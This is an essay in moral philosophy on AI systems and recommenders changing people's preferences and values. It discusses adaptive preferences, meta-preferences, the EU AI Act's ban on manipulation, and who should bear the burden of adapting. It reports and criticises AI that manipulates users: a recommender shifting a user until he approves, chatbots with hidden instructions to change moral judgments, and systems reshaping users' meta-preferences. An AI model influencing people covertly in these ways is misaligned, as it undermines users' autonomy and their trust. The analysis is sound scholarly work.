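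In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that the fox's change of mind is a problem because the influence behind it was covert. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only by staying hidden from them. Being unconscious isn't enough to make the process a problem, because people become hungry and sleepy unconsciously and are no less autonomous for it.

He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly to notice. People in the audience start to want ice cream and think it is because ice cream is delicious. If they learn about the advertisements, they may reject the craving or find their own reasons for keeping it. Either way, the advertisements no longer fully explain a preference that they accept as theirs. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows he believes it only because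 he can't reach them, whereas the Stoic can know how his desires changed and still keep them.

This handles ordinary social influence fairly well. Someone can happily admit that they came to love hiking because of their friends. It also makes Finley's case look better. Finley would say that jazz is wonderful, and an outsider would say that the feed showed Finley jazz because it held their attention. Both explanations can be true, and Finley could hear the outsider's and still love jazz. By contrast, an outsider's explanation of Elsa's love of jazz would hardly include her own account of it.

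Now consider three speakers of a dialect that a voice assistant handles badly. All three have started to speak to it in standard English.

The first still wishes she could speak normally. Her behaviour has adapted, but her preference has not.

The second speaker has come to feel that her dialect sounds sloppy, and she no longer wants the assistant to understand it. Suppose she learned that it had begun to sound sloppy to her only because a machine kept failing to recognise it. If she could no longer believe it was sloppy after learning this, her preference is a case of sour grapes.

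The third speaker expects no improvement for years and doesn't want to be annoyed every day, so she decides to stop minding and to use her dialect only with people. This is character planning, because she deliberately chose to change her own attitude. Whether she should have been the one to adjust is a separate question of fairness.

The company couldn't tell the second and third speakers apart, since neither complains any more. Fixing the assistant wouldn't reliably distinguish them either, because both might go back to their dialect. Researchers would have to ask each speaker why she stopped wanting to use her dialect, then check whether she still stands by her answer after hearing the full explanation.

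Elster's account also leaves some people out. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that he describes only one kind of adaptation, in which people give up a wish they can't fulfil. A child who grows up with an assistant that never understands the dialect may never form the wish. Adapting is also not always a mistake. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators would disregard adaptive preferences entirely. The third speaker's peace of mind has some value, and perhaps the second's does too.

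### Approving of one's own preferences

A more direct test is to ask whether the person approves of the change. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender can't respect its users' autonomy without information about their meta-preferences, meaning what they think of their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing so much good food.

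A recommender that led this person to like mushrooms would be helping them. But the earlier proposal might still penalise it if it shifted their preferences further than random recommendations would. Ashton and Franklin object that we can't tell whether a user welcomed a shift by analysing what caused it.

People care about how their preferences change, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call this kind of concern "preference-change preferences" in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Most people like to change by learning and dislike being manipulated, even towards something they want. Someone who hates mushrooms might be happy to come to like them through a series of good recipes, but resent an app that changed their taste by making them feel childish.

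Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender should ask before it shows something likely to change the user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. A user who learns that the system has classified them as a fan of 1970s musicals could say whether that fits the person they want to be. However, asking for consent depends on accurately predicting how a particular person will change, which is very difficult.

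A person can approve of a value without doing so consciously or explicitly. Colburn describes a talented geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever formally comparing the two careers. She still counts as approving if she could explain her choice when asked. Colburn adds that approval alone does not make a value someone's own, because the person's reflection must also be free of influences such as hypnosis.

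Kanwal and Tran turn approval into a formal limit on what a system may do:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the person's entire interaction with the system, θ_T is their preferences at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied they are when they look back with those preferences. The system must keep D below a tolerance ε.

This limit has the same weakness as final reward. Once converted, Bob approves of every push, so D is close to zero and the system passes. Kanwal and Tran have a separate rule that a system must not increase factual errors that influence someone's preferences, which would probably protect Bob. But they deliberately restrict this rule to facts, so it wouldn't apply to a system that moved someone from loyalty towards ambition without telling them anything false.

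### When approval is a product of the influence

A system that can change what people want may also be able to change their meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what to want. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could first alter a user's meta-preferences and then, with the user's full approval, change their preferences. They expect this to be harder because meta-preferences are more stable, but say that nobody knows how much harder.

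Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. If her approval decides which attitudes are truly hers, the obedience is hers and the reluctance is a flaw. Friedman thinks the reluctance may well be what is truly hers, and the obedience the flaw. Similarly, a man who talks to a chatbot every night might come to think that needing friends is immature. He would then treat his remaining urge to call a friend as a weakness, and it would count as one under a test based on his approval.

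One reply is to ask for approval in advance, before the influence could have produced it. This suits someone who wants help quitting smoking. But if Paul is right, people can't always know what they are approving, at least when the change is large.

Approval in advance can also hold people too firmly to their earlier values. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that, if that happens, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. An AI assistant that took such an instruction literally would hold a man of fifty to the views he had at twenty-five, even if he had given them up for good reasons. Much the same lock-in occurs when a system serves only a person's initial preferences.

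According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew combines the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each some weight, and estimates the future preferences from how other people have changed. Paul objects that this treats your future self as if it were somebody else. Pettigrew's method also needs a common scale for the preferences of different selves, the same difficulty as in adding ordinary Bob's scores to converted Bob's.

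Advance approval works better when people approve a method rather than a result. Callard's students agree to a course of study without knowing what they will value by the end. A user could likewise agree that a chatbot may challenge their opinions but not flatter them or hide its purpose, without deciding in advance where the conversations will lead.

The other reply is to ask people afterwards whether they approve of the change, but only once they know what caused it. This test is harder to pass than ordinary approval because covert influences lose their power when people understand them. Suppose Elsa leaves the cult, learns what it did to her, and finds that she still loves jazz for reasons she can explain. The cult wronged her, but the love of jazz now seems to be her own. So a value can have an illegitimate origin without the person having any reason to give it up.

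But people who are told what changed their views may not accept the explanation. Writers who learned straight after writing that their autocomplete assistant was biased didn't return to their earlier views, perhaps because they didn't apply what they had learned about the software to themselves. A fairer test would show people their own earlier answers and the answers of people who had written without the assistant, then ask whether they stood by the change.

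Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted values in conversations with Claude by relying on users' own later judgments. They instructed the rating model to count a change only if the user connected it to something the AI had said or done; regret alone was not enough. Signs of distortion included resentment at having deferred to the AI, or a feeling of having been "talked into" a moral position. These rules avoid false alarms but miss anyone who never comes to reject the change.

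An influence may be unacceptable even if the person fully understands it. Colburn claims that people must be free of covert influence to decide for themselves, but not that this is sufficient. Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who think that people can be manipulated while understanding exactly how the manipulation works. Someone may know why a video app keeps them up until three in the morning and stay up anyway. The explanation still holds once they know it, but they have lost the power to stop, so Colburn's test needs to be used together with Ammann's.

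Applying all these tests to every playlist would be unreasonable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the stricter the requirements should be. Systems with more influence should have to disclose more, their effects should be easier to contest and reverse, and their owners should be less able to cite engagement as proof that users are better off.

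### Where the EU AI Act draws the line

Article 5 of the EU AI Act turns some of these ideas into law by banning certain manipulative uses of AI. The 2021 draft covered subliminal techniques that distorted people's behaviour and caused physical or psychological harm. Franklin and colleagues took this as recognition that the method of influence matters as well as the outcome.

The final version of Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It tests both the process and the result. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

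A shopping assistant that used false warnings to frighten a customer into emptying a savings account would probably meet all these conditions, but most of the influences that researchers have measured would not. The chatbots in Teng and colleagues' experiment had hidden instructions to change people's moral judgments, which is arguably deceptive. But the participants only changed a rating on a scale, and it would be hard to show that anyone suffered significant harm. Teng and colleagues warn that profit-seeking companies could make manipulative persuasion seem normal. This could happen through many conversations that are each as harmless as the ones in the experiment. Finley's feed is even further from the ban, because it need not deceive anyone and loving jazz is not a harm.

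The wording does not exclude slow influence, but it fits a gradual change of values badly. There may be no single decision to point to. The person now judges the result by their new values, so they may not regard it as harm. They may also still be able to make informed decisions. For example, a woman who has slowly come to rank ambition above her family can fully understand a job offer and accept it for reasons she would have rejected five years earlier.

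There are good reasons for a ban to be narrow. A law against every unchosen influence on people's values would cover advertisements, novels and much schooling, and companies could not know in advance whether they were breaking it. But because Article 5 is so narrow, a company's compliance with it is only weak evidence that its system changes people's values legitimately.

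## Judging a change of values by what it does and whom it serves

If a dialect speaker deliberately stops minding that her voice assistant can't understand her, the change passes tests based on how it came about, because she chose it, knows why she chose it and could change her mind. But she has also spared the company the expense of fixing its product. People can just as freely come to accept things that ruin their health. Some philosophers therefore judge a change of values by its effects, including its effects on other people.

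### Values as tools

In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, van de Poel and Kudina (2022) take the view most favourable to change. They treat values as tools for handling moral problems. People carry these tools over from earlier experience and, to some extent, share them. Van de Poel and Kudina follow the American pragmatist John Dewey, who held that moral inquiry starts when a situation feels wrong, before anyone can say what the problem is. People then define the problem and try to solve it, using their existing values as hypotheses. If those values don't help, people may reinterpret them or develop new ones.

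One of their examples is the right to be forgotten. The early internet kept everything, which seemed a benefit. Then a teacher lost a job over an old Facebook photo with alcohol bottles in it, and people who had served their sentences long before couldn't find work because a search for their names showed the conviction first. People felt that something was wrong and asked for the information to be removed. After many disputes, including a case against Google at the EU's highest court, Europe recognised a right to be forgotten in 2014. A British law of 1974 already let people leave some convictions behind after a time, but people had much less need of such a right when records were hard to find. The change in values looks like a sensible response to a new problem.

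It is less clear who decides that the problem has been solved. Removing a search result solves it for the former offender but may create a problem for an employer who wanted to know about the offense. Van de Poel and Kudina say that people use their values to judge whether a solution has worked, and that these values may change during the inquiry. They also say that success depends largely on the outside world as well as on what people believe, so a problem isn't solved just because everyone stops being upset about it. But this doesn't settle which facts count. By 1930, Americans mostly agreed that streets were for cars, and anyone who regarded that as a solution was no longer counting the loss of the street as a place to play.

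Van de Poel and Kudina's simplest example has the same difficulty. Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She wants them all, remembers that she ought to be fair, decides that fairness means sharing according to need, and takes three. They point out that it would have made sense to ask Bob. But asking him may not be enough if he has been hungry for so long that he no longer expects more than one slice. On this account, people begin to inquire when they feel uneasy, and getting used to a problem can remove the unease without solving the problem.

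### Six ways technology changes morality

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe six ways technology can change what people believe is good or right. The first two concern decisions, the next three concern relationships, and the last concerns perception. The right-hand column of the table below adds conjectures about AI. Nobody has tested these conjectures in this form.

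| What technology changes | Danaher and Sætra's example | What AI might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The options people have | Ventilators can keep a body working after the brain has stopped, so doctors had to decide whether they could do this to preserve organs for donation | People can get comfort from a chatbot at 3 a.m., so waking a friend may come to seem inconsiderate |
| The costs of an option | Contraception cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and sex before marriage became more acceptable | A letter of condolence takes seconds to produce, so sending one may count for less |
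| Whom people can have relationships with | People can befriend strangers online, and must decide whether it is acceptable to stop replying without explanation | People may wonder whether they owe a companion chatbot anything |
| Burdens and expectations in a relationship | With email and smartphones, colleagues expect quick replies | Managers may expect polished prose from everyone |
| The balance of power | Car buyers can compare prices online and hang up on a pushy salesperson, and sellers have become more honest | Patients may question a doctor's advice more often and expect reasons |
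| How people see things | Ultrasound images led people to see a fetus as a separate being and a possible patient | People who compare themselves with machines may see hesitation as a defect |

One change can lead to another that nobody expected. Danaher and Sætra cite an argument that contraception, by making sex outside marriage more acceptable, indirectly increased the number of children born outside marriage, because some couples didn't use it and it sometimes failed. As such births became more common, the stigma weakened.

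They also suggest investigating whether technology tends to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice while increasing the later ones. Long-haul flights are one example, since travellers saw the convenience long before most thought about the climate. If this pattern is common, early judgments of a technology will usually be too generous. A month-long trial of an AI companion could show that people like it without showing what happens to their friendships over five years.

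In a reply, *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) argue that the list leaves out the role of concepts. The ventilator made it possible to keep a body alive without a working brain, but it was unclear what doctors were allowed to do with such a body. After a Harvard committee's report in 1968, "brain death" became an accepted concept and helped to justify switching off the ventilator and removing organs. Concepts can also slow change. People who use "moral agent" only for humans have a ready reason not to extend the term to robots. Hopster and colleagues leave open whether every moral change depends on a concept.

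Cars made the streets dangerous, but the word "jaywalker" helped shift the blame to pedestrians. Terms for AI's effects may influence blame in the same way. "Over-reliance" describes something a user does wrong, even when a designer has made an AI system's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

None of this shows whether a change was for the better. In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) argues that explaining a change of values and justifying it are largely independent tasks. His example is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands, where 40% of women were using it by 1976. Doctors had been reluctant to prescribe less reliable contraceptives for fear of contributing to abortions, and the pill removed that objection. People could accept this explanation and still disagree about whether the sexual revolution was moral progress, moral decline or neither, or reasonably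 say that they don't know yet.

Van de Poel suggests thinking of values as beliefs about what is good. A change of values would then be justified if new information or experience supported it, as cases of people losing jobs supported the right to be forgotten. This test is useful, but experience can be one-sided. Someone who takes every problem to a chatbot gets a lot of experience with chatbots but never finds out how a friend would have responded.

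### Health, safety and other basic capabilities

In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Although the widows were particularly deprived in health and nutrition, only 2.5% of them described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 45.6% of the widowers. A government that relied on these answers would have sent its doctors to the widowers. LibreTexts quotes the economist Amartya Sen's explanation that people in dire conditions may learn "to take pleasure in small mercies".

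The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses this survey in *Women and Human Development* and adds cases of her own. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, she met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. By the time she met them, they were protesting to the local government. When she asked what had changed most, they said, "We are cleaner now."

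Nussbaum's standard is a list of central capabilities, things people should be able to do and be whatever else they want from life, including health, bodily integrity, literacy and political liberty. When a society chooses its basic principles, she gives no weight to a habitual preference for going without one of these, however sincere. Many other adaptations are harmless, as when children stop wanting to fly like birds or short adults give up on basketball stardom. Elster's sour-grapes test can't separate these from the women's acceptance of dirty water, because in each case people stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Nussbaum's standard can, because people have a right to clean water but not to basketball stardom.

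Most of the changes that researchers have measured in AI users are too small to condemn by this standard. Changing one's mind about standardised testing, or giving success slightly more weight for a few minutes, takes away no basic capability. The standard would matter more for a man who has withdrawn from everyone and says that his chatbot is all he needs. Nussbaum would ask whether he could still have friends if he wanted them.

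Nussbaum supports her list with evidence that people who gain these capabilities don't want to lose them. Women who learn to read, for example, are glad they did and don't want to go back. This wouldn't be enough on its own, since Paul's vampires wouldn't go back either. Nussbaum also requires that people have experienced the capabilities, are well informed and are free from intimidation. She uses what they want only to support an independent argument about what a decent human life requires.

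The philosopher Serene Khader's definition applies more directly to people who endorse a harmful adaptation. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a preference is adaptive in her sense if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and is one we believe the person might give up after examining it and living in better conditions. Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require the process to be unconscious or irrational.

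She also warns of three mistakes that outsiders make, and each has a likely counterpart with AI:

- They take someone who is making the best of a bad situation to prefer that situation. A woman who confides in a chatbot because she can't afford a therapist may not prefer chatbots at all.
- They miss a trade-off. Khader describes a woman who risks HIV because refusing unprotected sex could cost her the income and physical security her husband provides. A dialect speaker who changes her accent at work may likewise care about her dialect but need the job.
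- They mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Somebody who talks to few people may always have liked it that way.

*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) takes the first warning further. It accepts that people sometimes have adaptive preferences but argues that this is less common than many writers think, because people who have accepted their situation may still prefer something better, even if they don't pursue it. A good way to find out whether they do is to offer them the better option. A company that says its users prefer the chatbot to human support could make a human easy to reach and see how many still choose the chatbot.

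### The charge of paternalism

Critics ask what right philosophers have to tell people that their preferences are bad for them. The objection is especially serious when well-off outsiders judge the preferences of poor women in other countries. It would also apply to a regulator who told lonely people they were wrong to enjoy their AI companions.

Nussbaum's main answer is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed a campaign to make all Pakistani women wear it. By the same reasoning, a government could fund places for people to meet, or require AI companions to be easy to leave, without pushing anyone to make friends.

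Nussbaum also denies that recognising adaptive preferences has to be condescending. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing from a British prison, compared Indians under colonial rule to servants in a country house, whose highest ambition was promotion to the upper rooms. He was criticising preferences that he and his compatriots had learned, and this criticism was a step towards independence.

Khader answers that outsiders should start with only a vague idea of flourishing, then work out with the people concerned what it means for them and what would help. This deals with much of the objection, but according to the review, Khader herself finds it hard to say what should happen when someone really doesn't want to flourish.

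Having a capability is also hard to separate from using it. Nussbaum cites John Stuart Mill's view that people's mental powers, like their physical ones, develop only through use. If he is right, people left free not to use a capability may lose it. Someone who chooses to avoid every difficult conversation for ten years, for example, may lose the ability to have one. The best protection may be to make sure people know about this risk and can relearn the skill later. The case for insisting on practice is stronger for children, who are still acquiring these skills.

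### Drift from what?

To say that someone's values have drifted, we have to compare them with the person's earlier values, but outside influences such as parents, schools, advertisers and older technologies shaped those too. For example, a person who thought her dialect sounded sloppy before she used a voice assistant probably learned this from other people.

The jaywalking norm shows why the starting point matters. Suppose self-driving cars become so good at stopping that people begin to walk in the road again and believe they have a right to. This would be a change in today's values caused by a machine, but it would also be partly a return to what people thought in 1910, before the car industry's campaign. If we treated every departure from today's norm as drift, we would protect the results of that campaign because it happened first.

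Nussbaum reports a general version of this argument from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He concludes that deferring to the status quo isn't neutral, because laws and institutions shape what people want. People's existing wants therefore can't provide a neutral justification for those laws. Even ownership affects preferences, since people tend to value an object more when they already own it than when they could buy it.

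The argument shows only that earlier values don't have authority simply because they are earlier. It doesn't give companies permission to influence people as they like, and a history of advertising doesn't excuse more manipulation. Researchers still need a baseline to detect a change in values, but they need another standard to judge whether the change was for the worse.

In *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023), O'Neill proposes giving old norms varying degrees of protection. The older a norm is, the stronger the initial reason to suspect that it does something important. That reason is weaker if the environment has changed a lot, and people can change a norm more confidently if they understand its function well. O'Neill then considers whether the norm advances the aims that people in a society share. Even an ancient norm can fail this test. She suggests that a society might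 replace some pregnancies with artificial wombs if doing so greatly improved the health of parents and infants, even though this would disrupt old ideas about women's special role in raising children.

On this view, the jaywalking norm deserves little deference. It is only about a century old, its history is well documented, and cars that brake reliably would change the conditions it was meant for. Turning to friends and family in distress is far older, and nobody fully understands what it does for people. Under O'Neill's rules, replacing it therefore calls for much more caution.

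Van de Poel criticized an earlier version of this approach, arguing that a technology can reinforce injustice without breaking any established norm. A voice assistant that works badly for some dialects is an example, because many speakers of those dialects were already expected to adjust to everyone else. O'Neill replies that the person judging can appeal to independent moral principles at the last step of her method. That answers the objection, but the judgment then depends mostly on those principles and very little on existing norms. The person judging also relies on their current aims, which a technology may already have changed.

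### The wrong of blocking a good change

Ammann argues that preventing drift by stopping AI systems from changing people's values at all can be a wrong in itself. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about would seem authoritarian to most of us. It would subject them to arbitrary power and prevent them from shaping their own lives. She also draws on Mill to argue that because people have often been wrong about what is good, they should act on their best current view while protecting their freedom to revise it.

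A system could obstruct such changes without forbidding anything, through value collapse, an idea Ammann borrows from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people express a value as a number, they pay more attention to what the number measures and less to everything else. A school that introduces grade averages may gradually lose sight of curiosity and wisdom, which grades don't measure, and then become worse at noticing that anything is missing.

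Ammann expects AI to strengthen this process. A person who reads job applications may realise from an unusual candidate that the firm's criteria are too narrow. A system that applies those criteria more consistently will reject the candidate, and the firm won't discover the problem. She also imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If it suggests only hobbies that fit his existing values, he is less likely to discover one he would have come to love. Unlike a system in reward lock-in, George's assistant may only be trying to help.

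These are predictions based on what happens with grades and step counts, and Ammann gives no measurements of AI's effect. An assistant could also widen George's choices, since it can suggest more hobbies than his friends can. Ammann accepts that AI might help people develop their values, though she considers exploitation the more immediate danger. George's dependence on the assistant also matters. If it only makes obvious suggestions and he can easily find ideas elsewhere, it hasn't wronged him, but the case is different if it chooses most of what he reads and whom he meets.

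One reader objected that our most basic values are the ones we don't want to change, and that what Ammann calls value change affects only the means to them. If that were right, designers could safely lock in the basic values and let everything else vary. But the same reader admitted that people are confused about their values and often can't tell which are basic, so a designer who tried to lock them in would risk choosing the wrong ones. It is also hard to describe Callard's aspirants, such as Bill, as changing only the means to their basic values.

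Protecting people from bad changes to their values can conflict with leaving room for good ones, so designers would have to restrict particular methods of influence, such as deception, rather than change in general.

### Who should have to adapt

Even a sensible change of values can burden the wrong people. Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera that Google introduced in 2013. Google promised wearers control over their own data, but people nearby couldn't tell whether a wearer was filming them, and grew suspicious of wearers in places such as cinemas and gym locker rooms. These bystanders developed richer ideas of privacy, which included being left alone in public as well as controlling one's data. On the pragmatist account, this was a fitting response to a new problem. But the people who had to rethink privacy hadn't bought the product, and Google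 could have reduced the problem by adding a clear signal that the camera was on.

The burden of adapting may be large in total and still not appear in any company's accounts. Suppose that a million dialect speakers each lose ten seconds a day repeating themselves to a voice assistant. Together they lose about a million hours a year. A hundred engineers working full time for a year would spend roughly 200,000 hours. If that were enough to fix the problem, it would soon save far more time than it took, but the company pays only for the engineers' time. These figures are invented, and some problems are much harder to fix. The figures also leave out the harm to someone who starts to feel ashamed of how she speaks.

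Sometimes people should be the ones to adapt, as they do around trains, and sometimes they benefit from adapting. Adapting can also harm other people. Drivers who learn to pass Autopilot's attention checks by nudging the wheel gain some free time, but they put themselves and others on the road at risk.

It can be hard to say who gains, even decades later. Danaher and Sætra describe a dispute about washing machines and other household appliances. According to one account, the appliances greatly reduced housework and allowed more women to take jobs. According to another, people began to expect cleaner clothes, and women did as much housework as before, or more. AI writing tools could have either effect on office workers. If employers respond to faster writing by expecting more of it, workers will have learned a new skill and adopted a higher standard without gaining any time.

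Danaher and Sætra also observe that the more powerful party in a relationship usually gets more of the benefit and makes more of the demands. Technology companies have an advantage because they can measure how well a system works for different groups, while each user sees only their own failures. If an assistant keeps misunderstanding a speaker, she may conclude that she speaks badly. If the company published its error rates by dialect, she could see that thousands of others had the same trouble, and they could ask the company to fix it.

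The speaker who decided to stop minding may have chosen wisely, and nobody needs to persuade her to be annoyed again, but the company may still owe her a product that understands her.
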